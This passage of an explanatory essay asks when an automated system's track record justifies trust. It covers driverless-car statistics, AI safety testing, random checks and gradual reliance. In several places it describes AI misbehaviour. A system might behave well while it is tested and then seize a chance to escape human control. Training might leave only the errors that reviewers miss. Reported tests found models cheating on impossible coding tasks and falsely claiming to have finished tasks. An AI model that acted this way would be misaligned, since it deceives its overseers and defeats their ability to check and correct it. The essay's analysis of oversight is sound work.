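The last column allows for some failures and gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously and been in 11 crashes, which was too little data to compare injuries or deaths with those of human drivers.

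The record has since become informative about injuries. In 2025, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles with no human driver. It reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. By September 2025, the total distance had reached 127 million miles. Such a large improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a 20% one. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, roughly 16 million miles would be enough to detect even a halving of the rate of reported injuries.

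The 127 million miles are still weak evidence about deaths. In 2024, the US had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so 127 million miles of average driving would involve about 1.5. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 22% chance of no deaths over that distance.

Waymo's software changed while the miles accumulated, so the record covers a series of versions. The 56.7 million miles were driven in four cities with mild winters, so they are poor evidence about driving on ice. Kalra and Paddock's calculation also treats every mile as a separate chance to fail, although cars that run the same software share its faults. The record is still good evidence about ordinary trips in the same cities, because people notice serious crashes, the cars have driven on the streets where they will be used, and society tolerated enough crashes to measure the rate.

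### Failures nobody can afford to observe

Some AI failures might be so serious that nobody could learn from them and try again. In an essay on giving advanced AI systems safe motivations, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers systems that could escape human control if they tried. Developers can train and test such a system only in situations where misbehaviour would do limited harm, and then have to rely on it to reject catastrophic options in situations they couldn't test. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

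This is a more serious version of the foreign-currency problem. The company could settle its doubts by testing a few foreign invoices, but here failing the decisive test would be the disaster people want to avoid. A system that intended to seize such an opportunity would also have a reason to behave well beforehand, so its record might look the same as a safe system's. Carlsmith adds that more capable systems have dangerous options in more situations, which leaves fewer situations where testing is safe.

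He still thinks trust is possible. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although this has never been tested, and engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. A system also only needs to behave safely in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. If it rejects a dangerous option once, that is meaningful evidence about the method used to build it, though each new kind of danger is another first attempt.

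The examples of the friend and the moon landing show that trust can be justified without a record of the exact situation, but in both cases people had other evidence. We know a lot about how friends behave, and the moon landing relied on well-tested physics and on parts that engineers could test separately. For AI systems, comparable evidence would have to come from understanding why they behave as they do. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this, because researchers can run an AI system through a vast number of safe situations and change one detail at a time, which they can't do with people. Researchers may also learn to interpret the system's internal processes. Such understanding could justify more trust than the record alone, but only if it also holds in the dangerous situations.

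*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, raises a related problem with using AI systems for safety research. Under the plan it examines, each generation of AI systems helps judge whether the next is safe, and people combine the results into an overall assessment. That assessment could be badly wrong even if no system is deliberately deceptive.

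One reason is correlated evidence. Their example is a set of ten papers, each suggesting that a new system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose people start with even odds that the system is safe, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it is. If the papers were independent, the odds would rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers show nothing if it is, the risk is

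0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%.

That is about 100 times as high, and more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

The other reason is that the remaining errors may be mostly ones that reviewers miss. Training that rewards a system for work reviewers approve of can remove the errors they notice and leave the others. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 tasks, and reviewers would notice 90 of them. If training removes 81 of those 90 and none of the others, the system will still make 19 errors in the same number of tasks, and reviewers will miss 10 of them. The record will show a 90% drop in errors, when the actual drop is 81%.

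Some of these problems may get worse with harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both, but the figures show why a good record on tasks a system can do is poor evidence of how it will behave on tasks it can't.

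Human researchers also make errors that reviewers miss, and in most sciences later experiments eventually expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because a wrong assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They don't measure how large these effects are. Their argument is most convincing for research judgements that people can't easily check, such as what an experiment on one model implies about a more capable one. It applies much less to tasks with a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem.

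### Random checks, revalidation and gradual reliance

A company can supplement the system's past record by continuing to check a random share of its decisions while it is in use. Each month's sample then measures that month's error rate, so the company doesn't have to assume that this month resembles the last.

Random checks limit the damage from a new fault. If people check 1% of decisions at random, the system will make about 100 errors, on average, before a checker sees one. There is a 5% chance that it will make about 300 or more. The average is the same for rare and common faults, because a rare fault takes longer to find but also causes errors more slowly. It is also the same whether or not the errors share a cause. Before the company notices the fault, it loses an average of about $10,000 if each error costs $100, or $100 million if each costs $1 million.

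Continued random checks therefore work well for tasks with many decisions where each error does little harm or can be reversed, and where a checker can recognize it. The company can sample larger payments at a higher rate and check the largest ones before sending them. But people have to check the sample soon after the system acts. If the system makes 10,000 payments in an hour and people read the sample the next morning, a fault can cause far more than 100 errors before they find it.

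To account for changes to its system, a company can revalidate it by testing each new version on a fresh random sample before relying on it. This suits tasks where test cases are plentiful and a moderate error rate is acceptable. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors, so a company that updates its system every week would need about 156,000 checks a year.

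Running the old and new versions on the same cases can often reduce the number that people need to judge. If the two versions disagree on only 1% of 200,000 documents, any change in the number of errors must come from those 2,000, and people can judge a random sample of them. But this comparison only shows whether the new version is better or worse on the kinds of cases it includes, and it will still miss failures that are too rare for the test to detect.

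The company can't skip revalidation just because updates are meant to be improvements. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large software systems, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it. Frequent changes can also make revalidation impractical. Bowkis and colleagues mention continued training on real work as a promising way to maintain performance when conditions change. But this training would keep changing the system, so the company would have to depend mainly on random checks during use.

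A company can also expand its use of an AI system in steps, starting with tasks whose errors it can reverse. It might let the system pay invoices of up to $100, then $1,000, then $10,000, and check a random sample at each step before raising the limit. The system then handles larger and more complicated invoices while the possible loss is still limited. In the earlier calculation, k is no longer zero. Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach for driverless cars, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence comes in.

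This approach covers tasks whose stakes can rise gradually and where performance at each step predicts performance at the next fairly well. It doesn't work if even the smallest version of a task could do irreversible harm, and it offers little protection against a system that behaves well until the stakes are high enough. For tasks the approach doesn't cover, Littlewood and Strigini discuss designing the surroundings so that nobody has to depend on extreme reliability. Nuclear plants, for example, use separate and redundant safety mechanisms. The company's bank could likewise refuse any payment above $10,000 without a person's signature. This protects the company only if the signer examines the payment instead of trusting the system's record.
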